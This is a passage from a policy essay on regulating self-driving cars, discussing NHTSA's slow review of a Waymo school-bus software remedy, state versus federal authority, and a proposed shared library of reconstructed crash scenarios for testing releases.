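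Regulators are also slow. NHTSA opened its query into the school-bus remedy almost a year after Waymo installed it. Federal agencies often take years to change a safety standard because they have to publish a draft, consider comments and defend the result in court, and a company may have replaced its software many times by then. But a hasty standard could be worse than a slow one. A rule based on one unusual crash might make every company's cars drive badly in ordinary traffic, and the agency could not withdraw it as easily as engineers withdraw an update.

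Fodouop would also give the federal government the leading role, arguing that states lack the expertise and that their rules affect people elsewhere. Common technical standards make sense for cars that run the same software in every state. But California closed its freeways to Waymo within days of the November incidents. By then, one remedy had already been accepted through the federal recall process, and it did not last. States should keep the power to impose temporary limits, even if the federal government writes the standards.

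NHTSA could adopt the most useful part of the idea without rewriting a standard after each crash. It could keep a shared collection of reconstructed events, add to it whenever an investigation finds a new kind of failure, and require every company to run its software on it before each major release. The agency would have to keep some variations of the events secret, or companies would tune their cars to the test. The January incident in Austin, including the remote assistant's wrong answer, would be a good early entry.
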